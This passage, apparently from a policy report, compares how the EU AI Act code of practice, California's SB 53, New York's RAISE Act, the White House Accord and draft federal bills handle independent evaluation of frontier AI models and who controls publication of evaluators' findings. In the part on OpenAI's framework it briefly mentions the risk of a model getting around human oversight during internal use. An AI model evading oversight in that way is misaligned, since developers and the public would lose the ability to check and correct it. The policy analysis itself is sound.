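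The company sends the AI Office a report on each model, along with any available reports by outside evaluators. In doing so, it must respect confidentiality agreements and let evaluators "maintain control over the publication of their findings". This wording protects evaluators from having a company publish their work without permission, but it gives them little help if a company wants to stop publication, because existing confidentiality agreements still apply.

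The code's most useful rule on delay covers models already on the market. Signatories promise to give some independent evaluators free access to these models, including versions with fewer safeguards, and not to retaliate against the evaluators for publishing. The evaluators must follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by at most 30 business days after the company learns of a finding. A longer delay is allowed only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

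The limit of thirty business days is about six weeks, and none of the agreements announced in late 2026 sets a comparable limit on the developer's review. But the limit does not apply to tests before release, when a finding could still affect the decision to launch. The public sees less than the AI Office does, because a company has to publish only a summary of its report, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The company may leave out sensitive commercial information.

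Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. The Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It does not require outside evaluation, but a large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

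A developer could apparently satisfy that last phrase with one sentence, such as "Two outside organizations tested the model for hacking ability over five days." It would not have to publish their reports or say whether it had approved them. If the outsiders' tests were part of the assessments described in its framework, it would have to summarize the results, but it would write the summary itself. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer would therefore take a legal risk by describing an evaluator's alarming finding as reassuring, but probably not by giving the finding little space.

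SB 53 also contains a redaction rule that would be useful in outside reports. A developer may redact its own published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe "the character and justification of the redaction", as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Evaluators have to negotiate for the right to explain cuts to their own reports, which the rule does not cover.

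New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to the California law. Like that law, it relies on developers to describe their own safety practices and does not require an outside evaluation. New York will create an office to oversee developers, and that office may learn more about outside testing than the public does.

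SB 53 and the EU's AI Act already affect how companies organize their safety work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses both laws to define the risks it covers. It applies to OpenAI's released models, and only "in some cases" to internal use, where the concern is a model getting around human oversight. Transluce will not be able to publish results on OpenAI's internal-only models, so the public could learn little about them from either the framework or Transluce.

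### The White House Accord and bills in Congress

According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 "pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". The pledge is voluntary, and a company can keep it while holding the right to block the evaluator's report. OpenAI's four pilots under the pledge all give the company some power over what the evaluators publish.

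| Rule | Does it require outside evaluation? | Does it require disclosure of the results? | Does it require disclosure of the publication terms? | Is it in force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | Yes, to the AI Office. The public may get a summary | No | Yes, but signing is voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | No | Summaries of the developer's risk assessments, and the extent of outsiders' involvement | No | Yes, since January 2026 |
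| New York's RAISE Act | No | Similar to California | No | From January 2027 |
| White House Accord | Companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators | Not part of that pledge | Not part of that pledge | A voluntary pledge from 2026 |

Congress may add binding federal rules. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic's draft would not require evaluators to have a license, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording because it was "not precise enough".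 Neither bill was in force then, so neither required anyone to test a model or publish the results.

Whether governments should license evaluators is disputed, and the outcome could affect publication. A government could require licensed evaluators to publish their terms with developers, and a developer that objected would find no licensed evaluator willing to work with it. Without licensing, that developer could turn to an evaluator with lower standards. But licensing could also reduce the already small number of evaluators, and a government could use it to exclude its critics.

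Several other proposals would reduce developers' power to choose their evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticizes safety claims' continued dependence on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies selected, and proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supports outside assessment for reducing conflicts of interest, but warns that evaluators still struggle to build tests that measure what they intend.

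A law could require outside audits and still let developers redact the reports the public sees. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024 but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor of their choice every year. The developer would have redacted the auditor's report before publishing it, but would have had to give the state's attorney general access to the full text on request, so a public official could have checked what was removed.
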